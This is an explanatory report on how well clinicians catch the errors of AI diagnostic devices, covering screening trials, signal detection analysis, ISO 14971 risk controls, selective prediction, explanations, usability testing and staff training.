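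The check breaks even when the device's error rate is *w*/(*c* + *w*), or about 3.8% in this example. Below that rate, the check does more harm than good unless the clinician also becomes less inclined to overrule the device. At an error rate of 1%, the clinician would have to overrule fewer than about 0.5% of the device's correct outputs for the check to help.

Real clinicians may have a much higher break-even point. Participants in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues rejected half of the wrong recommendations and about 16% of the correct ones, which puts their break-even point at around 24%. This is only a rough guide because the experiment was very different from clinical practice.

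### Missed disease and false alarms

The formula counts every error equally, but a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall do very different amounts of harm. The next table splits the same totals into these two kinds of error, again with invented numbers. In each row, 500 of the 10,000 patients have the disease.

| | Missed disease | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device wrong 1% of the time, no check | 40 | 60 | 100 |
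| The same device with a clinician's check | 29 | 219 | 248 |
| Device wrong 5% of the time, no check | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| The same device with a clinician's check | 70 | 370 | 440 |

With the more accurate device, the clinician catches half of the misses and half of the false alarms, but wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs, both positive and negative. Most of the patients are healthy, so nearly all the new errors are false alarms. The check prevents 11 misses and adds 159 false alarms. If a miss does more than about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm, the check is worth having even though it more than doubles the number of errors.

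With the less accurate device, the clinician is better at spotting false alarms than misses, as the mammography experiments suggest clinicians are. The clinician catches 240 of the 450 false alarms but only 10 of the 50 misses. In the 190 wrongful overrides, the clinician dismisses 30 true alarms and calls 160 healthy patients ill. Total errors fall by 60, with 80 fewer false alarms but 20 more patients sent home with undetected disease. If a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm, this check makes patients less safe.

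A hospital therefore needs separate catch and override rates for positive and negative outputs, and it needs to judge how bad each kind of error is. A single accuracy figure for "clinician plus device" can rise even as safety falls.

### When the clinician and the device fail on the same patients

How well clinicians perform on their own is not enough to estimate how many of a device's errors they will catch. Suppose that, among patients who have a disease, the device misses 10% and a clinician reading alone misses 15%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 15% of 10%, or 1.5% of the patients. But if the clinician misses 60% of the patients whom the device misses, both will miss 6%, four times as many. In that case, the clinician performs well mainly on patients whom the device has already found. The clinician's own miss rate is 15% in both cases, so a hospital can't tell from the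 two separate accuracy figures which case it is in.

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an experiment with 27 independently written versions of a program, each run on a million tests. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is expected if some inputs are harder than others, because a hard input can make otherwise unrelated programs fail. Faint or ambiguous disease could well make a radiologist and a neural network fail on the same case.

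Screening data show some of this overlap. The newer version of the software tested in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. It was therefore much weaker on the cancers that radiologists had not found. Some interval cancers, however, don't show on the screening image, so checking the image can't find them. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at the images of 46 interval cancers and classed 19 as true negatives and only 8 as plainly missed. The software in that study had marked the right place in 16.

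Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting a model, hospitals measure how often it and their clinicians are wrong on the same cases. Clinicians record their diagnosis before seeing the model's, and evaluators sort each case into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. Overall, the clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, about half the 1.5% in the example.

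This audit was proposed for language models, but the arithmetic applies to any diagnostic device. The proposal is to reject a model if shared errors exceed, say, 1.2 times the number expected if the clinician's and model's errors were independent, and to treat the audit as inconclusive if the confidence interval spans that limit. This requires a large sample. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. A small audit can reveal serious overlap but will almost never rule it out, and few hospitals could establish the right answer for 20,000 cases on their own.

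The clinician's and the model's judgements can also easily lose their independence once either is exposed to the other. Automation bias can lead clinicians to defer to the model, but the clinician's opinion can also influence the model's output. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a language model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A clinician who took that agreement as confirmation would mostly be relying on their own opinion.

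### The ability to spot errors and the readiness to override

The catch rate and the wrongful override rate tend to rise and fall together, because a clinician who overrides the device more often will change more of its right answers as well as its wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates two reasons why these rates might differ between clinicians, which are their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and their readiness to override, meaning how suspicious an output must seem before they act.

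In the simplest model, each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the clinician, who overrides it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the levels of suspicion for wrong and correct outputs form two overlapping bell curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines the clinician's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, written *d*′, as the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. A clinician with a *d*′ of zero is guessing.

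The catch rate of 50% and wrongful override rate of 2% used above correspond to a discrimination ability (*d*′) of about 2.05. The table keeps *d*′ fixed and changes only the threshold.

| Readiness to override | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors left if the device makes 500 in 10,000 | Errors left if it makes 100 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 6.31% | 749 | 655 |
| Moderate | 50% | 2.00% | 440 | 248 |
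| Low | 30% | 0.50% | 397 | 119 |
| Very low | 10% | 0.04% | 454 | 94 |

If a hospital tells this clinician to be more sceptical, the catch rate rises to 70%, but errors increase with both devices. With the more accurate device, the clinician does best by overriding very rarely, and even then removes only about six errors in 100. To gain much more, the clinician would have to get better at recognising wrong outputs, perhaps through better information about the patient or the device.

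The best threshold for overriding the device depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm results from missing an error or overriding a correct output. If the device is wrong 1% of the time and the two mistakes are equally harmful, the clinician should override only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one. At an error rate of 5%, the figure is 19. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as overriding a correct output, the threshold at a 1% error rate falls from 99 to about 10. A low catch rate may therefore reflect a sensible threshold for a device that is nearly always right, rather than carelessness.

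The threshold should also depend on the device's output. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person using a reasonably good alarm should need less evidence of a problem when the alarm sounds than when it stays silent. By the same reasoning, a faint shadow on a mammogram might justify a recall if the software has marked the image but not if it has cleared it. Some reliance on the device is therefore correct, and it becomes automation bias only when it exceeds what the device's accuracy warrants.

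Ordinary measures can't separate a user's ability from their readiness. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that researchers usually report accuracy and how often people agree with the system, and that neither shows whether the system's design has moved the user's threshold.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used signal detection to explain how people respond to advice that contradicts them. They analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, two on skin cancer, two on colonoscopy and the rest on non-medical tasks such as spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted them, people kept their own answer 80% of the time if the advice was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. Those rates imply a *d*′ of only about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling wrong advice from right. They rejected most of the wrong advice largely because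 they were reluctant to change their answers, and so they rejected most of the correct advice too.

### What happens when researchers test the whole arrangement

Few hospitals know the rates the formula needs, but a trial can compare final decisions directly. The choice of comparison matters because clinicians using a device can do better than clinicians alone but worse than the device alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call it synergy when the combination does better than both.

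*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to its abstract. On average, humans and AI working together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations were more likely to succeed where humans outperformed the AI, MIT Sloan reports. This fits the two-sided formula, since a person who is better than the system has more errors to correct and is presumably better at recognising them. But the experiments are now several years old, and the average is a poor guide to any particular device.

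Newer reviews have not overturned this result. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which clinicians working with language models did not reliably outperform the better of the two working alone. Jackson and colleagues describe an AI system for chest X-rays that did not improve clinicians' diagnoses.

The benefit also depends on who does the checking. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes mammography software that raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. On its own, the software outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists in earlier test sets. A hospital using it would have some radiologists who were better than the software and others who were worse, so their checks would not be equally useful.

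Breast screening provides the best evidence from real patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. All the radiologists could see the software's marks. The comparison group had standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

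| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

The trial did not show that AI-supported screening reduced interval cancers. News reports described a 12% fall, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did meet its stated aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The gain in sensitivity is better supported but needs careful interpretation. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. The AI group therefore had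 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening round, and a few might never have caused symptoms. The expert panel thinks such overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the result, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later rounds of screening should give a firmer answer.

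MASAI shows that one radiologist with this software can replace two radiologists for most mammograms. It can't show how much that one radiologist adds, because no group in the trial used the software alone. Gommers said that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The article also notes that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that most of its radiologists were experienced.

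### Should a clinician check every case?

The best argument for checking every case is that a device's known error rate is an average from past cases, and an update or a new scanner can suddenly make the device less accurate. A clinician who reads every case offers some protection until somebody notices the change. Clinicians may also have information about the patient that the device lacks. If nobody checks the patients the device clears, the hospital loses a way to find missed disease before symptoms appear.

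However, a clinician's check can also add more errors than it removes. The clinician in the earlier example catches 50% of the device's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct results. In normal use, when the device is wrong 1% of the time, the check adds a net 148 errors per 10,000 cases. If a fault raises the device's error rate to 10%, the check removes a net 320 errors per 10,000 cases. If all errors count equally, the check does more good than harm overall only if the fault affects nearly a third of all cases or more. A hospital that monitored its results well would find a fault that large much sooner. The calculation changes if misses are much worse than false alarms, which is why checking every case is easier to defend for cancer or stroke than for a test that a laboratory can repeat.

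A clinician can check only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the device with 100 errors in 10,000 cases flags 1,000 cases as uncertain, and these contain 60 of the errors. If the clinician checks only those cases, 30 of the 60 errors remain, the clinician adds about 19 new ones, and the 40 errors elsewhere go unchecked. The total is 89, compared with 100 for the device alone and 248 if the clinician checks everything. But if the device's uncertainty doesn't predict its errors, the flagged cases will contain only ten of them and the total will be 115. The approach therefore depends on how well the device, or some other rule, predicts where it will fail. Errors the device makes with confidence still go unchecked.

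Disagreement between a person and the AI can also be used to select cases for a second check. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI disagreed with the first person and was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, whereas people given its advice accepted it only 34% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people given its advice. The procedure was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but letting more of its errors through might be unacceptable where those errors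 are especially dangerous. Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by recombining existing judgements, so their study doesn't show whether it works as well in a busy clinic.

Screening programmes have tried related arrangements with real patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against recalling a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious areas marked. This can find cancers that the first readers missed, but it saves them no work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study of independent AI reading, found double reading plus AI better than double reading alone. *Artificial intelligence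 in breast cancer screening* reviews such workflows, including one that recalled women in the top 1% of AI risk scores unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive. In signal detection terms, that rule sets a high threshold in advance for overriding the software.

The case for letting a device act alone is strongest when the device is more accurate than anyone available to check it. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, a guide from a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes an application that reads quantitative PCR tests, which measure genetic material in a sample. The FDA requires manufacturers to disable intervention by the molecular biologist in this application because the AI alone is more precise and reliable than the two together. According to the guide, a model trained on few examples of a rare disease may still need a human to perform at its best.

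In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports on a Spanish screening study of 31,301 women. Software classed low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. For comparison, the researchers also put all the women's mammograms through standard double reading. The partly automated approach cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about six extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

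Those totals combine the effects of giving radiologists help with the mammograms they read and leaving the rest unread. Better detection in the first group could offset missed cancers in the second, so before leaving any mammograms unread, a programme would need to know how many cancers the software missed that two readers would have found. A miss is also harder to discover later if nobody looked at the image. Even so, the study weakens the claim that a clinician must read every mammogram to keep detection high.

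The largest trial now under way will not settle that claim. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes EDITH, a study of nearly 700,000 women that will test whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two. According to dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer*, women will be randomly assigned to standard reading or one of two AI-assisted groups, and at least one human expert will look at every image.

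## What should be built into the device before anyone relies on a clinician to catch its errors?

Clinicians miss many of a device's wrong outputs, and their checks can introduce new errors. Preventing wrong outputs, or keeping them from reaching the clinician, is therefore safer than relying on someone to notice them. ISO 14971, the standard procedure for managing the risks of medical devices, including software, leads manufacturers towards the same conclusion.

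### The ISO 14971 process

*Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) describes a six-step risk management process. The process could apply, for example, to software that reads head scans and moves those with signs of bleeding to the top of the radiologist's queue.

The manufacturer begins with a plan that includes criteria for which risks are acceptable. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) requires these criteria to be objective but doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, so two manufacturers could judge the same software differently. Writing the criteria down before testing still makes it harder to loosen them once the results come in.

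The manufacturer next assesses the risks. It describes the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that it did not intend but could expect from readily predictable human behaviour. It then identifies hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and the hazardous situations that expose people to them. In the example, the hazard is a wrong "no bleed" output, the hazardous situation is a patient with a bleed waiting at the bottom of the queue, and the harm is brain damage from late treatment. The manufacturer estimates the probability and severity of each possible harm, including the milder ones, because a frequent mild harm can carry more risk than a rare severe one.

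If a risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer has to control it, verify that the control works and estimate the risk again. When no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may try to show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If they don't, it has to change the device, narrow the intended use or abandon the product.

The manufacturer then considers all the residual risks together, since several small ones can add up to a large one. Before putting the device on sale, it checks whether it has carried out the plan. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer collects information about it in use and reopens the assessment if, for example, a risk proves larger than estimated.

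A manufacturer's estimate of the probability of harm can easily come to depend on an assumption about how many errors clinicians catch. Suppose the software is wrong on 100 of 10,000 scans, and one in ten uncorrected errors causes serious harm. If the manufacturer assumes that radiologists catch 95% of the errors, five get through and the expected number of serious harms is 0.5. If radiologists actually catch 40%, 60 errors get through and the expected number is 6, twelve times the estimate, even though the software performs as the manufacturer said it would.

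### The order of risk controls

ISO 14971 ranks the ways of reducing a risk. The first choice is an inherently safe design, in which the hazardous situation cannot occur. Van Vroonhoven's examples include electrical equipment with live parts that nobody can touch. If this is impossible, the manufacturer adds protective measures, such as covers, barriers and alarms, which make harm less likely or less severe. If the risk is still too high, the manufacturer gives users information for safety, such as warnings and instructions. Van Vroonhoven treats training as a way of providing this information, so training also ranks last.

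The ranking makes sense because each step down generally relies more on the user. An electrically live part that nobody can reach is safe even when the user is tired or new to the job, but a warning works only if the user reads it, remembers it and acts on it at the right moment.

A machine-learning device can't be designed to avoid every wrong output, because diseased and healthy patients overlap in the data. But a manufacturer can rule out particular hazardous situations. If the software performs badly on children, for instance, the manufacturer can block it from analysing their scans.

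A statement that the clinician will review the output is information for safety if it appears only in the instructions. If the software won't release a report until the clinician has entered a separate reading, that block is closer to a protective measure. The boundary isn't sharp, since alarms count as protective measures even though somebody has to respond to them.

A manufacturer that relies mainly on clinical review should therefore be able to explain why better design and protective features could not reduce the risk enough. It must also verify that the review is effective, which in practice means measuring the catch rate. Because ISO 14971 requires a check for new risks that a control introduces, the manufacturer also needs to know the wrongful override rate.

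A manufacturer can't just blame careless users for the errors that get through. IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering, defines use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A device malfunction is not a use error, but a clinician's failure to correct a wrong output plausibly is. The standard has a separate category, abnormal use, for conduct such as intentionally disregarding safety information. Automation bias is usually unintentional, and so many experiments have documented it that manufacturers should predict it and plan for it.

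Van Vroonhoven counts a statement to users as a risk control only if it tells them how to reduce the risk, such as "read every unflagged scan within an hour." A statement like "this software misses 14% of bleeds" only discloses the residual risk.

### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds for machine learning

ISO/TS 24971-2 is a technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to machine-learning devices. ISO published it in June 2026, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), and the Estonian standards catalogue lists it as valid from 17 June.

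It grew out of work by the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US non-profit that writes standards for medical technology. After joint workshops and two white papers, the two bodies agreed to write guidance on applying ISO 14971 to AI, according to BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023). AAMI issued a first version in 2022, which the FDA recognised. In 2023 the partners published the guidance as BS/AAMI 34971 in Britain and TIR34971 in the United States, with the same technical content (AAMI, 2023). They intended it from the start to become the basis of international guidance. ISO held a vote on a draft between August and November 2025, and a second vote on a revised draft from February to May 2026.

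The new specification leaves the ISO 14971 process and its requirements unchanged. NSF considers its most useful part to be a table that traces hazards to possible harms and suggests controls. The table's 15 rows cover subjects including data quality, bias and overtrust. Overtrust is close in meaning to automation bias and was already in the 2023 guidance. The specification also has a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to a fully autonomous device that keeps learning, and distinguishes planned retraining from continuous learning after sale.

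NSF's main criticism is that the document identifies what manufacturers should worry about but rarely specifies how much to worry or how to measure the problem. For example, it mentions thresholds for detecting drift without developing them. ISO 14971 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk either, so a manufacturer that relies on clinicians will probably have to set and justify its own minimum for the share of errors clinicians must catch.

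The specification also excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI. NSF finds this boundary hard to draw, because a language model restricted to choosing between a few fixed categories works much like an ordinary classifier.

### Refusing unsuitable inputs

A device can check each input before analysing it. Simple rules can reject a scan because of the patient's age, the body part or the make of scanner. A statistical check can reject images that differ too much from the training data. The device produces no output for the scans it rejects, so it can't mislead the clinician with a wrong answer about them.

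How much an input check helps depends on how many of the errors come from unsuitable inputs. Suppose 300 of 10,000 scans fall outside the intended use, and the software is wrong on 20% of them and 4% of the rest. That makes 448 errors. If the check rejects 90% of the unsuitable scans and mistakenly rejects 1% of the suitable ones, it removes about 58 errors and leaves about 390. Clinicians then have to read the 367 rejected scans without the software's help.

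This reduction is worthwhile if the errors prevented are serious, and it fits the ISO order well. But most of the errors in the example occur on ordinary scans from suitable patients, where such a check can do very little. The rules also need reliable information. A device that reads a patient's age from the scan's electronic label can't reject a child's scan if the label is blank, unless the manufacturer makes it reject blank labels too.

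### Withholding uncertain outputs

A device can also analyse a case and then withhold the result if it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. They have often evaluated it with simulations, assuming that clinicians who get no output will decide as they would have without the device.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), each with its own treatment. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the model's scores or only the correct ones, with a message that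 the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table shows treatment decisions for conditions on which the model was likely to mislead.

| | Correct decisions | Missed treatment, among patients who needed it | Unnecessary treatment, among patients who did not need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong outputs shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong outputs withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

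Withholding the wrong outputs eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment. It did not reduce missed treatment, which was as common as when clinicians saw the wrong outputs and 11 percentage points more common than without AI. Missed treatment may be more harmful than unnecessary treatment in acute respiratory failure.

The clinicians may have taken "defers to you" as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores still shown for other conditions drew attention to those conditions. If the model shows a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure, the doctor may stop at pneumonia. They cite an earlier study, on a wildlife conservation task, which found that withholding did reduce the harm from wrong AI outputs. Participants in that study saw either the model's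 whole answer or none of it, so no partial answer could distract them.

The experiment's design favored selective prediction because the researchers already knew the right diagnoses and could withhold every wrong output, along with a few correct ones. A real device has to estimate which outputs are wrong, and its confident errors will still reach the clinician. The comparison with no AI is also weaker than the comparison between the two AI groups, because clinicians always saw the cases without AI first and may have become tired or careless by the later ones.

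Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments with AI than without it, compared with 13 points more for clinicians who had never used such tools. This might mean familiarity helps, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups.

A blank space can influence a decision, so the manufacturer could have the screen label the condition "not assessed" and require the clinician to record a judgement on it before continuing. This seems sensible, though the experiment didn't test it, and it would take the clinician extra time whenever the device withholds an output.

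### Showing the output after the clinician's own reading

Software can enforce an independent first reading by hiding its output until the clinician has recorded an opinion, but the output can still influence the final decision. Rainey's radiographers gave an opinion before they saw the model's feedback, and the feedback still did not help them when the model was wrong. In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians also reviewed each case before seeing the model's scores, but they did not have to commit to a diagnosis first. Wrong scores lowered their accuracy considerably, so a short delay before the output appears is unlikely to be enough.

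Asking a second person to settle disagreements may work better than asking the first clinician to reconsider. Berger's simulations support this on average, although the second person let through more of the AI's errors. To test directly whether delaying the AI's output helps, a study could give similar clinicians the same cases and the same wrong outputs, showing the output to half of them from the start and to the rest only after they had recorded their own reading.

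Withholding the device's output until the clinician records an opinion defeats the purpose of triage software, which has to reorder the queue before anyone reads the scans. Busy clinicians may also enter a hasty opinion just to unlock the output. But the recorded opinions show the manufacturer how often clinicians change their minds after seeing the output and, once the true diagnosis is known, whether they were right to do so. Few other designs collect this information during ordinary work.

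### Displaying uncertainty

In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about devices that give wrong answers with apparent confidence, and one surgeon feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question a confident answer. In *The Human Side of AI Medical Devices*, Sridhar, an engineer at the device manufacturer Medtronic, recommends confidence indicators or probability ranges so that clinicians treat the output as one piece of evidence among several. The article offers no data on whether such displays work.

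Confidence scores only work if they are accurate. Suppose a device marks 100 outputs as 90% certain, but only 75 are right. A clinician who trusts the display expects 10 errors and gets 25, so the display encourages less checking of outputs that need more. Manufacturers can correct this by calibration, which means adjusting the scores to match the observed frequencies. Calibration from one hospital may not hold at another, because disease prevalence can differ.

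Experiments have given little evidence that displaying a score is enough to protect against a model's errors. In the 2025 trial, the model scored each of three conditions from 0 to 100, on a colour scale from "unlikely" to "likely". The researchers had adjusted the scores for prevalence so that 50 was the dividing line for each condition. Clinicians who saw wrong scores made the right decision only half the time. Hedman's participants also saw probabilities, and abandoned many correct diagnoses. Neither study included a group that saw the same answers without the numbers, so the scores may have helped a little or made the wrong answers more persuasive.

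Displaying uncertainty takes little extra work once a manufacturer has calibrated the device, and it gives clinicians a reason to look harder at borderline cases. But the display can't flag errors that the device makes with high confidence.

### Giving explanations

An explanation could in principle help a clinician judge whether to believe an output. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) draws its main technical distinction between models that people can follow directly, such as decision trees, and explanations added afterwards to models that are too complex to follow. A second method produces these added explanations by approximating the model's behaviour. It might highlight the part of a scan that seems to have influenced the result.

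The approximation can be poor. Hildt describes a study of three neural networks that classified brain scans by stage of dementia, all with accuracy above 82%. The same explanation method produced maps that highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. A clinician who saw only one of these maps could easily mistake it for a medical reason for the classification.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image-based explanations help clinicians recognise a biased model, also using cases of acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians from 13 US states saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 without. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and by 2.9 points when they saw the predictions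 alone. Accuracy fell seriously when the models were deliberately biased, and the explanations did not restore it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations did reveal the fault, some by showing that the model was relying on low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Perhaps the clinicians did not recognise what the highlighted area meant. A busy doctor may not work out that a mark over bone on a chest X-ray means the model is using bone density. An explanation is probably easier to use when it points to evidence that the clinician already knows how to judge, like the passages that Leroy's autism software underlines in a child's records. The experiment with that software included too few wrong suggestions to show whether this helps.

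Explanations might also help when clinicians ignore correct outputs. Hildt describes software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen, recognised cardiac arrests faster than the dispatchers did, and missed fewer of them. In a randomised trial, its alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised. Some researchers think explanations would have made the dispatchers more willing to trust the alerts. But nobody studied why the dispatchers disregarded them, and the software's many false alarms are another possible reason.

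Explanations improve safety only if they help clinicians tell correct outputs from wrong ones. If they merely make clinicians more willing to accept outputs, clinicians will accept more wrong ones too. Hildt finds very little empirical evidence on whether explanations help clinicians make this distinction, so a manufacturer should test its own explanations before counting them as a risk control.

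### Testing whether users catch errors

Usability engineering under IEC 62366-1 gives manufacturers a natural place for that test. They already use it to study risks from use error, and van Vroonhoven says that the findings must feed back into the ISO 14971 process. For a machine-learning device, the manufacturer could ask representative users to work through realistic cases, some with wrong outputs, and count how often they reach the right decision. (Article 14 of the EU AI Act separately requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.)

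Testing should measure whether clinicians reject the device's wrong outputs, because they can find the right button and read the result correctly but still accept a wrong diagnosis. The wrong outputs should include both misses and false alarms, and should come from the device's own errors on real cases, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot. The test also needs enough correct outputs to measure how often clinicians wrongly override the device, and a comparison group working without it to show how many of the errors clinicians would have made anyway.

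A small test can badly misestimate how often users catch errors. If 15 users each see one wrong output and 12 of them catch it, the catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%. A manufacturer whose risk assessment assumes an 80% catch rate could not rely on that result. If 100 users each see one wrong output, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points. It is somewhat larger if the 100 outputs are shared among fewer users, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

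The test must be much larger if errors appear only as often as they do in practice. If the device is wrong 1% of the time, 100 wrong outputs require 10,000 readings, or 500 cases for each of 20 users. At about 30 seconds a case, roughly the pace of Taib's mammogram readers, each user would need just over four hours, which is feasible over a few sessions. Nine of the respiratory failure cases took about 20 minutes, so 500 would take more than 18 hours. If the dangerous error is a missed cancer that occurs once in 1,000 screenings, the test would need 100,000 readings.

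For rare errors, a manufacturer could instead run the test at several error frequencies, such as 20%, 5% and 2%, with a separate group of users for each. If users catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, the catch rate in practice is probably even lower, and the risk assessment should assume a lower rate. Manufacturers that test only at 20% will not know whether their result depends on users expecting mistakes.

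Tests should also reproduce clinicians' normal workload. Participants in the 2025 experiment could stop the survey and return to it later, which few hospital doctors can do with a patient in respiratory failure. A more realistic test would include interruptions, other tasks and the usual time per case, and would run both early and late in a shift. It should also let users do what they would normally do when in doubt, such as open an older scan or call a colleague, since removing those options could make the catch rate look too low.

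Before the test, the manufacturer should decide what catch rate it needs, just as it sets the criteria for acceptable risk in advance. If users fall short, it should first look for a change to the model, the intended use or the interface, and then test again. A stronger warning in the manual is the easiest response, but it ranks lowest in the ISO order.

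## What should clinical staff be trained to do, before use and when the device errs?

ISO 14971 ranks training last among the controls a manufacturer can use, but a hospital that relies on clinicians to catch a device's errors still needs to train them. Before using the device, staff need to know which patients it suits and how it tends to fail. They also need a procedure for when an output looks wrong.

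### General AI literacy and training on one device

General AI literacy is knowledge that applies to any device: how a model learns from data, why it may do worse on patients unlike those it learned from, and how automation bias affects decisions. *Foundational AI education for all healthcare workers*, from Health Education England (which planned NHS staff training until it merged into NHS England in 2023), recommends it for the whole workforce, including people who will never use a device. In *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?*, Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024) think a few hours would be enough for most of this. They expect that every clinician will soon see patients whose earlier care involved AI and be asked about it.

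They would also correct the common misconception that current products keep learning from patient data during use. In most cases, the software will keep making the same mistake until the manufacturer changes the model, but a doctor who believes it is still learning might assume that the mistake will stop once staff have corrected it a few times.

A radiographer with only general AI literacy won't know whether the software on the screen works on children's X-rays, so staff also need training on the particular device. Official documents don't always separate the two kinds of training clearly. Health Education England says that foundational teaching should aim at awareness and not at skills, yet its list for all staff includes four skills that appear word for word in its list for users of a single device. One of these, weighing a prediction against other clinical information, surely belongs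 in device training, because the weight a prediction deserves depends on how accurate that device is for that kind of patient.

Manufacturers provide most device training at present, according to interviewees in Health Education England's *Product-specific user training*. Small companies may not have the staff to teach large numbers of people across many hospitals. Manufacturers also have an interest in presenting their products well. Interviewees in Health Education England's *Overview of suggested approach* said that in many places suppliers were shaping what staff knew about AI, which is a reason to have independent teaching materials.

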